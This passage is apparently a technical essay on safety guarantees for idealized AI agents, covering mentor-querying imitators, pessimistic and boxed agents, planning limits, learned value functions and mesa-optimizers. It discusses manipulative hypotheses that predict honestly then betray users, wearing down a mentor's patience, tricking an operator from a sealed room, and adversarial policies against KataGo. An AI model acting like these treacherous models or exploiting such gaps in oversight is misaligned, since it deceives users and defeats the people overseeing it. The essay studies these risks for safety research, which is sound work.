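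But he thought the example wildly unrealistic. If the next observation were a paragraph of text, he argued, at least half of the models ranked above the true one would predict it wrongly and drop out. If each answer removes half of the false models, a thousand answers are enough to eliminate $2^{1000}$ of them. He was unsure whether this phase would ever end. If it did, the remaining models could all predict correctly and would err only on purpose. The number of questions would then depend on how much weight the manipulative models had compared with the true one.

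### Kosoy's voting rule

Kosoy proposed an algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. She assumed that the mentor has two possible actions, 0 and 1, that every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and that all manipulative hypotheses together have at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action, and calls the totals $p_0$ and $p_1$:

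- If $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, it chooses 0.
- If $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, it chooses 1.
- Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

Manipulative hypotheses can shift the vote by at most $\varepsilon$, so they cannot overturn a larger majority. When the algorithm does ask, the two sides are nearly equal, and the answer removes about half of the remaining weight. This can happen only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times before the remaining weight is close to $\varepsilon$. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more, which can happen about $\varepsilon/\delta$ times. The total number of questions is therefore of order

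$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this comes to roughly a thousand questions, whereas Christiano's example would need a million. But in that example nearly all the weight is on false hypotheses that would cause a catastrophe, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the vote doesn't reduce the number of questions.

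Kosoy's rule can safely discard unlikely hypotheses because it only requires that the true hypothesis be kept. It also relies on the assumption that a predictor is safe if it uses any part of the prior that contains no manipulative hypotheses. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. In another comment, she pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis, which is a difficulty for assumptions of this kind.

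Christiano agreed that the algorithm settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and deterministic mentors. For mentors who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow with $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$. His main doubt was about the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$, which he thought had a significant probability of being $2^{100}$ or more. He noted that a model of a person might take a trillion bits. It would therefore be unsurprising if an honest model took 100 more bits than a manipulative one, which would be enough to produce such a ratio.

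Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. He reasoned that a manipulative model has to compute both the truth and when to betray the user, so the part that computes the truth must be simpler on its own. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program that generates it. For example, a short program can produce a long one and then run it. This is true of programs in general, but it doesn't show that manipulative models are shorter. The two-stage prior that Kosoy suggested, described in the previous section, was meant to keep the ratio small by design.

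They also disagreed about whether manipulative models would fail one at a time. Cohen argued that spreading out the failures helps the manipulative models as a group by using up the mentor's patience, but that no individual model gains by failing early. He expected many of them to choose the same few important moments, so that one question would expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid any moment when a question was nearly certain. If there were two billion such models and the mentor could answer only a billion questions, some good opportunities would have to carry at most an even chance of a question. Cohen replied that the imitator asks in response to the disagreement itself, so a model would trigger a question whichever moment it chose, as long as the truth was still in the set.

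Cohen's reply successfully defends the safety theorem, which holds no matter when the models fail. But the reply does not limit the number of questions an operator may have to answer. An operator who has answered a billion of them may raise $\alpha$, and then the theorem may no longer apply. Cohen himself mentioned that a manipulative model could wait for this.

### Can an ensemble of networks stand in for the posterior?

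All these rules compare many hypotheses, but Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run only one most of the time. He suggested that training a neural network resembles a search for the MAP model. Running enough networks for Kosoy's vote would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about $\varepsilon/\delta$. Kosoy answered that an efficient learner should also be able to consider several hypotheses, because an efficient manipulative hypothesis must be aware of at least two, itself and the world it is trying to deceive.

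An ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings and learn from the same data, is the obvious candidate for such a learner. Kosoy suggested that random starting points, or noise added during training, might produce something like the top models of the posterior. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this. He pointed to evidence that large networks from the same training process behave very similarly and become more alike as they grow. He also argued that a local search, which improves a network in small steps, finds whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach, which may not be the one the designers' prior favors. The boxed agent has the same problem, since its memory penalty works only if the search selects models according to it.

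Shared errors limit what an ensemble can do. Suppose each network independently has a 30% chance of missing a danger. The chance that all five networks in an ensemble miss it is then about 0.2%. But if there is also a 5% chance that a flaw in the training process makes every network miss it, the ensemble will fail at least 5% of the time, however many networks it has. Another commenter raised this objection to the conservative imitator. Cohen agreed that the networks' errors may be correlated, and said his claim to have solved the problem applied only in theory, to idealized Bayesian reasoning.

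The similarity that Hubinger described is only indirect evidence on this point. Networks that agree on ordinary data may still disagree in new situations, where the imitator depends on their disagreement. Researchers could test this more directly with a problem whose posterior they can calculate exactly, such as the restaurant problem with its half a million policies. They could count how many of the plausible policies an ensemble represents.

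In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues say that an ensemble "may be a step in the right direction" for approximating the imitator's set of plausible policies. But they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it "covers all the relevant modes of the posterior". A mode is a peak in the posterior, formed by a group of similar models that all fit well.

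The pessimistic agent's warnings may come from models that hold a millionth of the posterior or less, so an ensemble of ten networks would almost certainly miss them even if it behaved exactly like ten random draws from the posterior. A real ensemble is probably worse, because training pushes each network toward the best fit, which makes the ensemble more like ten attempts to find the MAP model.

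Kosoy also suggested a method that does not require storing rare models in advance. For each prediction, the system would train a second model that fits the past data but makes the opposite prediction, then compare how quickly the two models learn or how large their internal weights become. If the second model is nearly as easy to find as the first, the system has reason to ask for help. A pessimistic agent using this method would look for a simple model that fits the history and predicts disaster from the action the agent is about to take. Such a model always exists if the class contains the event-penalizing versions, so the agent would have to judge how much more complex it is than the best model. Kosoy offered the idea as speculation, and it would require separate training for every decision.

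## What happens when exhaustive planning gives way to limited search?

An agent with the right models still has to plan, and exact planning is infeasible even for short tasks. In the 2019 forum discussion of the boxed agent, Christiano pointed out that the agent evaluates its model about $2^n$ times for an episode of $n$ two-way choices. He bet that $2^n$ humans would do at least as well, since they could run the same brute-force search or find a smarter method. Cohen replied that tree search or something better would replace this exhaustive planning. If the replacement broke benignity, he thought the most plausible cause would be "a new attack surface for optimization daemons", but left that question for later. Christiano was sympathetic but preferred to model the planner explicitly, by assuming some property that real planning algorithms can have and then showing how to use any algorithm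 with that property.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes a daemon as an optimizer that forms inside a system under heavy optimization pressure and may pursue a goal of its own. Natural selection is the standard example, because in optimizing DNA for reproduction it produced human brains, which often pursue other things. Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization* gives the newer name, mesa-optimizer. One safeguard Arbital lists is to search only a space that cannot contain a daemon, however strong the pressure. A plain tree search seems to meet this condition, because it builds only a table of visit counts and average rewards, but a trained network that guides the search may not.

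### Cutting off the future

The simplest way to limit planning is to ignore everything after a certain step. Cohen and Hutter do this in an algorithm for their pessimistic agent. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, everything after $k$ steps is worth at most $\gamma^k$. To keep this below a margin $\varepsilon$, the algorithm looks ahead

$$k = \lceil \log_\gamma \varepsilon \rceil$$

steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 459 steps. With two actions, one observation and two possible rewards, each step can go four ways, which gives about $10^{276}$ histories. The algorithm evaluates every one of them, so it shows that the agent is computable but does not make it practical.

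The algorithm is also more cautious than the ideal agent because it picks the worst model afresh at every step, whereas the ideal agent scores a whole plan by the single worst model. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 1 on odd steps and 0 on even steps, and another predicts the reverse. Either model alone gives any plan a value of about one half. The algorithm uses whichever model predicts 0 at each step, so it values every plan at zero and calls the mentor. This example, which is not in the paper, shows that the algorithm can underestimate the ideal value by much more than $\varepsilon$.

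Neither change weakens the safety theorem, because an action that causes the event still scores exactly zero in the event-penalizing model, no matter how short the lookahead is.

A planner that is guaranteed only to approximate the values of actions is more dangerous. Suppose its estimates can be off by up to 0.01. A permitted action has a worst-case value of 0.008, and a forbidden action, one that would cause the unprecedented event, has a value of 0. The planner might estimate these values at 0.003 and 0.006 respectively and choose the forbidden action. Having the agent call the mentor when every action has a value of exactly zero does not help, because the estimates are above zero.

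The designers can repair this by making the agent defer whenever its best estimate is $\varepsilon$ or less. A forbidden action can never have an estimate above $\varepsilon$, so the agent never takes one on its own. To keep the agent from deferring forever, $\varepsilon$ should be less than half the smallest reward the real environment ever gives. The leading models eventually predict the results of the agent's actual behavior correctly, so the agent's best worst-case value eventually exceeds any number below that smallest reward, including $2\varepsilon$. An error of $\varepsilon$ then still leaves the estimate above the threshold. Cohen and Hutter do not give this repair, but it follows from their lemmas.

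Small errors can still add up to a large loss of reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a series of choices that each lose 0.01 can lose 1 in total, which is the whole range of possible values.

### How tree search works, and how slowly it can fail

Monte Carlo tree search does not evaluate every future. The version that Veness and colleagues use repeats four steps until time runs out:

- It follows the existing tree from the current history down to its edge.
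- It adds a new node there.
- It plays out the rest of the future with random actions, drawing each percept from the world-model.
- It updates the average reward of every node on the path.

On the way down, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat V(ha) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $T$ counts visits. The second term grows for neglected actions, so the search eventually returns to every one of them. As the number of simulations goes to infinity, the estimates converge to the expectimax values and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero.

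This rule can take a very long time to find the best action. Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a problem that shows this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and extended it to the rule used in AlphaZero. In the problem, an agent can stop or continue at each of 20 steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing all 20 times gives 1. The average rewards make continuing look worse from the start. AlphaZero's rule needs more than $10^{200}$ simulations to find the reward of 1, while a full search of a tree that deep would check about a million endings. The calculation assumes that the network guiding the search rates both actions equally, so a well-trained network could avoid this delay.

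Coquelin and Munos also designed a variant with a much better worst-case guarantee. It explores more near the start of the tree, but samples good and bad branches almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth. The variant therefore loses much of the efficiency that makes tree search attractive.

When an agent that maximizes reward in a benign model misses the best plan, the only consequence is less reward. But a planner that used the same rule to search for the worst case could overlook a disaster that follows a series of mild-looking steps.

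### What the simulations have to catch

The pessimistic agent's theorem needs very little search. Suppose the agent simulates every available action at least once in every model in its set, and scores each action by its lowest average return across the models. In the event-penalizing model, every simulation of a forbidden action returns exactly zero, whatever actions follow, so any action with a positive score is permitted. If no action has a positive score, the agent defers. The published proof then holds even if the simulations are short and the later actions are random. This observation is not in the paper, and it means the theorem requires much less exact planning than it first appears to. The computational burden comes from running every model in the set.

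The planner must keep the models separate for this to work. Veness and colleagues instead draw percepts from the mixture, so a bad outcome predicted by a model with a millionth of the weight affects about one simulation in a million.

The Golden Handcuffs agent cannot keep them separate in the same way, because it decides by the average over its mixture. Suppose its mixture gives an action a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting endless punishment at $-30{,}000$. Other rewards are at most 1, so the action's value is about $-2$ or lower, and a mentor should take over. But 1,000 simulations of the action all miss the punishment with probability

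$$(1 - 10^{-4})^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

Nine times out of ten, the agent sees only ordinary rewards, so it acts. It would need about 30,000 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing the punishment once. If the designers raise the penalty $L$ to make the agent heed rarer dangers, the number of simulations must rise in proportion. The estimates average out to the correct value over many searches, but the safety theorem requires them to be correct in every search.

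Designers could reduce the computation required by simulating the models that predict punishment more often than their weights warrant and then correcting the average, but they would first have to know which models those are.

### An agent with limited search

Veness and colleagues tested their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, on nine problems. It uses context trees as its models and searched 2 to 12 steps ahead. On the eight smaller problems, it came close to optimal performance with 250 to 25,000 simulations per decision, which took a tenth of a second to about 13 seconds.

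Deeper search made the most difference on a problem in which the agent sits facing two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. The agent can hear where the tiger is only while seated, but must stand up to open a door. Tree search earned an average reward of 3.97 per step. A simpler planner, which tried each first action and then acted at random, earned $-0.97$ with the same number of simulations. On the other seven small problems, the two planners' averages differed by at most 0.05.

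The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. With four steps of lookahead, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable.

These tests measured competence, and none gave the agent a way to seize its reward signal or do anything its designers had ruled out. But the agent's design conflicts with the safety theorems. An agent that searches only a few steps ahead values new information only if it pays off within those steps, so Veness and colleagues made theirs take random actions while it learned. In Pac-Man, it still chose about 37% of its actions at random after 100,000 steps. A random action can cause an unprecedented event, however pessimistic the rest of the agent is. Their argument that the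 agent learns to act optimally also assumes that no mistake is permanent, which excludes the environments where the safety theorems matter most.

### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a search tree. It predicts its own future behavior with a mixture of policies, $\zeta$. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that each policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. The agent then chooses

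$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward that its world-model mixture $\xi$ predicts if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ expects. If this improves on its usual behavior, its predictions of itself change, and it can improve again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as an extreme form of a common method, in which a system trains a model on the results of its own planning and then uses that model to choose actions.

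The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal assumes that the agent's own policy is in its class of policies, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that the proof does not construct such a class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Even if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction, it still fails in some computable environment for a suitable choice of programming language. Roughly, the agent can get stuck when a reward requires persistence. Suppose a prize comes only after ten steps in a row that each reduce the agent's reward. An agent that plans three steps ahead and expects to give up after that has no reason to start, and by not starting it confirms its prediction.

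*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the optimality proof by adding random exploration, which brings the agent within a small margin of the optimum in the long run. But self-prediction without this exploration is safer. An event-penalizing model predicts zero reward after a forbidden action whatever the agent does next, so a pessimistic agent could use self-prediction and still avoid the action. Random exploration removes that protection. If an agent explores on 1% of its steps and one action in ten is forbidden, it has about a 63% chance of taking a forbidden action within 1,000 steps. To avoid this risk, a mentor would have to explore in the agent's place.

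### Search selects errors

Choosing the best of many noisy estimates favors the ones that are too high. If 1,000 options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, the highest estimate is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. For example, if every option has a true value of 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate averages about 0.82.

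More simulations reduce sampling error but not model error. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 for familiar actions and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. If there are 1,000 of each and all are equally good, the familiar action that looks best is overvalued by about 0.03 and the unfamiliar one by about 0.32, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar action. A wider search makes this worse because it finds larger errors. The pessimistic agent counteracts the effect only if some model in its set gives the unfamiliar action a low value.

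Ha and Schmidhuber reported a case of this in *World Models* (2018). They trained a controller inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The controller learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing. In the least random version of the model, it scored about 2,090, but in the real game it scored about 190, slightly worse than random play. When they made the model's predictions more random, the controller could no longer rely on such flaws and scored about 1,090 in the real game.

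Search does not necessarily correct the errors of a learned evaluation. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program that combines tree search with a trained network. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go badly by ordinary standards. Its main method leads KataGo to misjudge a large circular group of stones until the group can no longer be saved. Even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, the opponent won 72% of the time.

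Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

The Go results show that a system can overrate some positions even if it is superhuman on ordinary ones. An agent in a sealed room would not normally face an opponent that had practiced against it for millions of games, but its own planner also searches for positions that its evaluation overrates.

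### Does weak search create outside ambitions?

Poor planning does not affect the boxed agent's benignity theorem, but it weakens the guarantee that the agent matches its mentor's reward. If the search always finds a plan whose predicted reward is within $\delta$ of the best for the episode, the agent eventually earns at least the mentor's reward minus $\delta$. This follows from Cohen and colleagues' proof for exact planning, because the model still becomes accurate about whatever policy the agent follows.

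The remaining step is the informal one, from a benign model to an unambitious agent. A weak planner will consider strange plans and sometimes choose them. But the definition of a benign model covers every sequence of actions, including foolish ones, and influence outside the room doesn't raise the episode's reward in any of them. Two plans with the same effects inside the room have the same predicted rewards, even if one would also gain the agent power outside. Sampling noise may favor either plan, but there is no reason to expect it to systematically favor the one that gains power.

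Plain search seems to have the kind of property Christiano asked for, because it ranks plans only by estimates of the current episode's reward in the current model. It may still do damage by accident, since the agent's actions are text and a text can have large effects once the operator leaves the room. An exact planner could also choose such a text.

Limited search may even make the agent safer while its model is not yet benign. An agent that plans with the memory-cell model still has to find a way to trick the operator, and a short search may not find one. This protection is unreliable because a single message could be enough to trick the operator. The protection also disappears as the search improves.

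### When a learned value function guides the search

Practical planners rarely play every simulation out to the end. AlphaZero, for example, uses a trained network to estimate the value of a position where the search stops. The function that produces this estimate, called a value function, can introduce incentives that the world-model does not contain.

The most direct way a value network could make the agent ambitious is through a training mistake at the boundary between episodes. Many training methods teach the network that a situation is worth its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. If the designers apply this rule across the end of an episode, the network learns to value whatever makes the next episode go well. The boxed agent might then favor messages that lead the operator to find a more generous replacement. This could happen even with a perfectly benign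 world-model, because the ambition would come from the value function.

Designers can limit an agent's objective to immediate reward, but the way they select agents can still create an incentive to pursue later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested agents in a setting where the action with the higher immediate reward led to lower rewards at the next step. The agents' training objective counted only the immediate reward, so they should have ignored the later effect. But when an outer training process repeatedly copied the more successful agents in a population, agents learned to give up immediate reward for later reward. The outer process compared agents over many steps, and those that made this trade did better.

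The same could happen to a boxed agent whose designers keep whichever version earns the most over a hundred episodes. Suppose one version gives up 1 point in each episode to influence the operator, which adds 3 points to the next episode. It gains about 2 points per episode over a version that maximizes reward only within each episode, so the designers would keep it. Krueger and colleagues found that regularly moving agents between environments could reduce the effect, because an agent then no longer benefits from the changes it caused.

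Designers could also train and select the value function only on separate simulated episodes inside the current world-model, an option Cohen and colleagues do not discuss. If that model is benign, influence outside the room earns no reward in the simulations, and no simulated episode can benefit from an earlier one. The designers would have to retrain the value network whenever the agent adopted a substantially different model, because the old network could preserve incentives from a model that was not benign.

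A learned value function causes a different problem for agents that defer to a mentor. It may give a forbidden action a value of 0.02 when a simulation in the event-penalizing model would give exactly zero. Deferring whenever the value falls below a threshold fixes this only if the designers know how large the network's errors can be. Nobody has a reliable limit on those errors for situations unlike any in the training data, and an unprecedented event is by definition such a situation.

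Training on real experience makes this worse, because a value function that learns only from rewards the agent has received would not reflect the punishments that keep the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious. It would therefore rate a dangerous new action much like an ordinary one.

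## Can a trained network contain the hypotheses the proofs ruled out?

A trained network can replace the world-model as well as the value function. Such a network has no explicit prior, so theorems about priors do not apply to it directly. They might still apply approximately if training a network approximates universal prediction. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that if networks succeed because they approximate universal prediction, it may be feasible to build a Golden Handcuffs agent with existing machine learning techniques. But a network that closely approximated universal prediction might also contain the manipulative hypotheses that people fear in the universal prior.

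### How closely do networks resemble universal prediction?

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to create the resemblance on purpose. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. In theory, a network that minimizes its average error on such data makes the same predictions as a Bayes mixture over the programs. This requires unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

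Grau-Moya and colleagues first tested the idea on data from random context trees, for which a computer can calculate the exact mixture. The largest transformer matched the exact mixture's performance. On the random programs, larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark based on the programs' lengths. Transformers trained on these programs also did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as reversing a string. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did not generalize to sequences of 1,024. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of the ideal predictor.

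The networks may also be limited by the amount of training data, which they do not discuss. Their settings give each network at most 64 million sequences. A program that random sampling produces once in $2^{40}$ tries would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing at all. A network may handle such programs well by generalizing from others, but training does not test whether it does. Event-penalizing models and manipulative hypotheses are both in this rare part of the mixture, so good average performance is little evidence of how a network handles them.

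Ordinary networks may be biased toward simple rules even without special training data. Sterkenburg describes an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave a network random weights and recorded which function it computed from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. The probability of a function $f$ was roughly $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, where $\tilde{K}(f)$ measures the length of a description of $f$ after compression by a standard file-compression method. The pattern barely depended on how they drew the weights.

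Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a more exact connection. The theorem concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can use a growing memory. Suppose we measure the size of each weight in units of the smallest allowed size, raise these numbers to a fixed power $p \ge 1$ and add them up. Let $N(f)$ be the smallest total with which any such network can compute a function $f$. For functions with long programs,

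$$N(f) \approx \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

When every nonzero weight has the smallest allowed size, the total is a count of the nonzero weights. A program can describe a network by listing the positions and values of these weights, and the positions take up most of the list. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero and then run it. A function whose shortest program has a million bits therefore needs about 50,000 nonzero weights.

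Developers routinely use weight decay to keep a network's weights small. Musat's theorem implies that if training found the best possible trade-off between small weights and accurate predictions, the result would compress the data about as well as the MAP model under the universal prior. But the theorem is too coarse to transfer a safety proof. It shows only that the ratio of the two quantities it compares approaches 1, so it can't be used to determine which of two programs, each about a million bits long, needs smaller weights if they differ by a 100-bit clause, which may be all that separates an honest model from a manipulative one. The theorem also covers only the best possible weights, which training may not find.

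The resemblance is weaker for the mixture as a whole. Musat considered very wide looped networks with independent random weights. As the width grows, either almost none of the networks have small weights, or almost none ever produce any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still yield a sensible prior over programs. If looped networks imitate only the MAP model, that is a problem for agents that defer to a mentor, because their caution comes from models ranked far below the MAP model.

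Lucius Bushnaq makes a broader claim in *Proof idea*. He describes Bayesian learning on recurrent networks as equivalent to universal induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and he regards it as a low-compute approximation to Bayesian learning. In a later dialogue, *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, he hedges the claim with "maybe, sorta, kind of".

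Part of the claim is easy to prove. Suppose a Bayesian learner begins with its belief spread evenly over a region of possible weights with volume $V$. Let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of the weights that match some good predictor to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every prediction. After $n$ predictions, the learner's total log loss exceeds the good predictor's by at most

$$n\varepsilon + \log_2 \frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}$$

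The last term has the role of program length but need not equal it. The same bound holds for a learner that fits polynomials, which cannot run programs.

There is a more basic objection. Training does not search over programs. It adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time the designers have already fixed, so results about the universal prior or speed priors do not carry over automatically. But one circuit can hold many different algorithms, and training still has to select among them. Earlier work cited by Musat also proved that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can in principle carry out any computation, so the total running time need not be fixed.

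Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison is meaningful. For any computable prediction method, someone could design a programming language in which the method counts as a finite approximation to universal induction. The language only has to make that method the sole program that runs within the chosen limits. Also, no computable approximation can learn every computable pattern, the ability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg recommends asking which data a method's biases suit. The same advice applies to safety, because the theorems depend on particular models having particular weights, and a general resemblance to universal prediction does not establish that.

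### Could a manipulative hypothesis arise in training?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizers" for the inner optimizers described in the previous section. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, gives a short argument that training could produce a harmful one. A rich space of models contains some that pursue goals of their own. A powerful search returns only models that score very well, and some of the goal-directed models will score that well, so the search may return one of them. Demski does not claim that this must happen, but he complains that nobody has a strong argument that it won't.

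A capable network probably does some kind of reasoning. A table that lists the right answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs needs about $10^{30}$ entries, so a network of practical size has to compute its answers. If the data come from people, accurate prediction also requires some representation of people's goals and plans. Demski points out that a model that can already do this would need few extra bits to plan on its own behalf. He also thinks a short piece of added code might turn any honest model into a treacherous one, in which case no penalty on length could reliably separate the two.

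The weak point is the step from representing goals to having them. A novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. Demski's argument shows that a model with its own aims need not be much more complex than an honest one, but not that training would produce such a model.

Simulated civilizations, at least, seem to need far too much computation for a trained network to contain them. A network with a trillion weights performs roughly two trillion operations for each word or word fragment it predicts. Even if it wrote a million of these as intermediate steps, it would perform only about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, whereas simulating a universe took $10^{50}$ in the earlier example. Random Boolean functions provide another reason for doubt. The malign-prior argument requires that a short program with very complicated output count as simple. File compression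 mostly detects repetition, so it treats the digits of $\pi$ as random even though a short program can print them. If networks favor what compresses well in this sense, having simple laws does little to make a simulated universe count as simple. This inference rests on small networks, however, and Musat's looped networks do favor short programs whatever their output looks like.

Limits on computation don't rule out a reasoner that works without simulating a universe. Demski notes that a person's brain does about the same amount of work for each successive thought, so a limit that allows human-level performance also allows human-level scheming. He adds that a long-running system, such as one that controls air traffic, could spread a dangerous computation over months. This would require memory that lasts that long, so a network that starts each episode afresh, with no notes from earlier ones,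 could not do it.

The way training works is a more general reason for doubt. Gradient descent builds a model through many small changes, each of which reduces error on the current data. A manipulative model needs an aim, some knowledge of its situation and a way to recognize the right moment. If partial versions of these do not improve prediction, training does not push the model toward them. Natural selection also works in small steps, and it produced goal-directed brains only because simpler brains were already useful. Partial goals could similarly help an agent trained to earn reward, but it is less obvious how they would help a network that only predicts. Demski rejects this distinction between agents and predictors because no theory establishes when mesa-optimizers arise. That is a good reason not to rely on the distinction, but it is not evidence that predictors are equally at risk.

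A manipulative model also has no advantage in training error, because it predicts just as the honest one does until it betrays its user. Weight decay may even slightly disfavor it. One commenter on Demski's post asked whether such a model would have to keep track of two goals at once, which would be a continuing disadvantage. But equal training error also means that training does little to remove a manipulative model once it exists, just as Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of two models' weights unchanged while they agree. The same commenter worried about research that finds many different settings of a network's weights with very low error, because each additional setting might be deceptive, even though engineers find such results reassuring. Counting the deceptive settings does not show how often training reaches them, which matters more.

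Experiments show that trained models can have traits that nobody would notice by reading their training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy became fonder of owls too, although the data never mentioned them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. But neither experiment found a simulator or a reasoner waiting for a chance to misbehave. The owl preference passed between models with nearly identical weights, and the hostile answers appeared in response to ordinary questions.

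### Bad prior or bad search?

Demski's post started a dispute about the source of the danger. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the only distinctive problem with inner optimizers is that they can manipulate an imperfect search. He regarded all other cases as mistakes in what the designers asked for.

His example is a villain called Dr Nefarious, who knows that people will ask a model to predict him. If the model predicts him correctly, he controls its output and can use it to manipulate them, and if it doesn't, it is a poor predictor. A better search cannot help, because a correct prediction is what gives him control. Wentworth held that the objective, the data and the prior together define what the designers want. For instance, swapping "true" and "false" in the data has the same effect as swapping them in the objective. If the designers got the whole combination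 right, he argued, the best-scoring model would be safe, and harm could come only from a search that failed to find it.

Demski replied that machine learning rarely has such a complete specification. Developers want a model that works on future data, but they cannot measure that yet, so they use the error on past data as a substitute and then add corrections. For example, they may stop training early, accepting a higher error on past data because the model tends to work better on new data. Here the prior and the search blend into a single inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some models rather than others. Demski also argued that someone has to solve the problem of malign priors, whatever it is called.

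Evan Hubinger was not sure that whether the universal prior is harmless had much to do with whether real networks are. Even if the prior turned out to be harmless, he said, the bias of real networks might still favor manipulative models. Demski answered that in that case he would argue for approximating the universal prior more directly and against using networks, though he admitted this would mean giving up a lot.

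The safety proofs follow Wentworth's division. The boxed agent's proof, for example, assumes a prior that penalizes the wrong models and a search that finds the top-ranked model, or at least one within a fixed factor of it. Demski's reply explains that designers cannot check these assumptions for a network because they have no explicit prior to inspect, and so cannot measure how far the trained model is from the top-ranked one. Hubinger's doubt is more serious for anyone who hopes to transfer the proofs. If a network's bias has little to do with the universal prior, then neither repairing that prior nor showing that it is malign provides evidence about networks.

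### A memory penalty with nothing to act on

The boxed agent's prior multiplies a model's weight by $\beta$ for every memory cell the model needs during an episode. In a network of fixed design, every setting of the parameters has the same number of layers and the same space for intermediate results. All the models the network could become therefore have the same memory, so a penalty on that memory does not change their relative weights in the prior.

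A smaller network would limit the memory of both honest and non-benign models. It would separate them only if the designers found a size that could hold a good model of the room but not a model in which reward depends on the outside world. They have no obvious way to find this size, and a network that has already learned from a large part of the internet is surely far larger.

Such a network already stores a great deal about the outside world in its weights, and it can use this knowledge at any step of an episode. This also undermines the intuition behind the penalty, that representing the outside world takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues closed a similar gap for Turing machines with the $\log_2 S$ term. Weight decay penalizes stored knowledge somewhat, but it does not add a further penalty when the network uses that knowledge to predict rewards.

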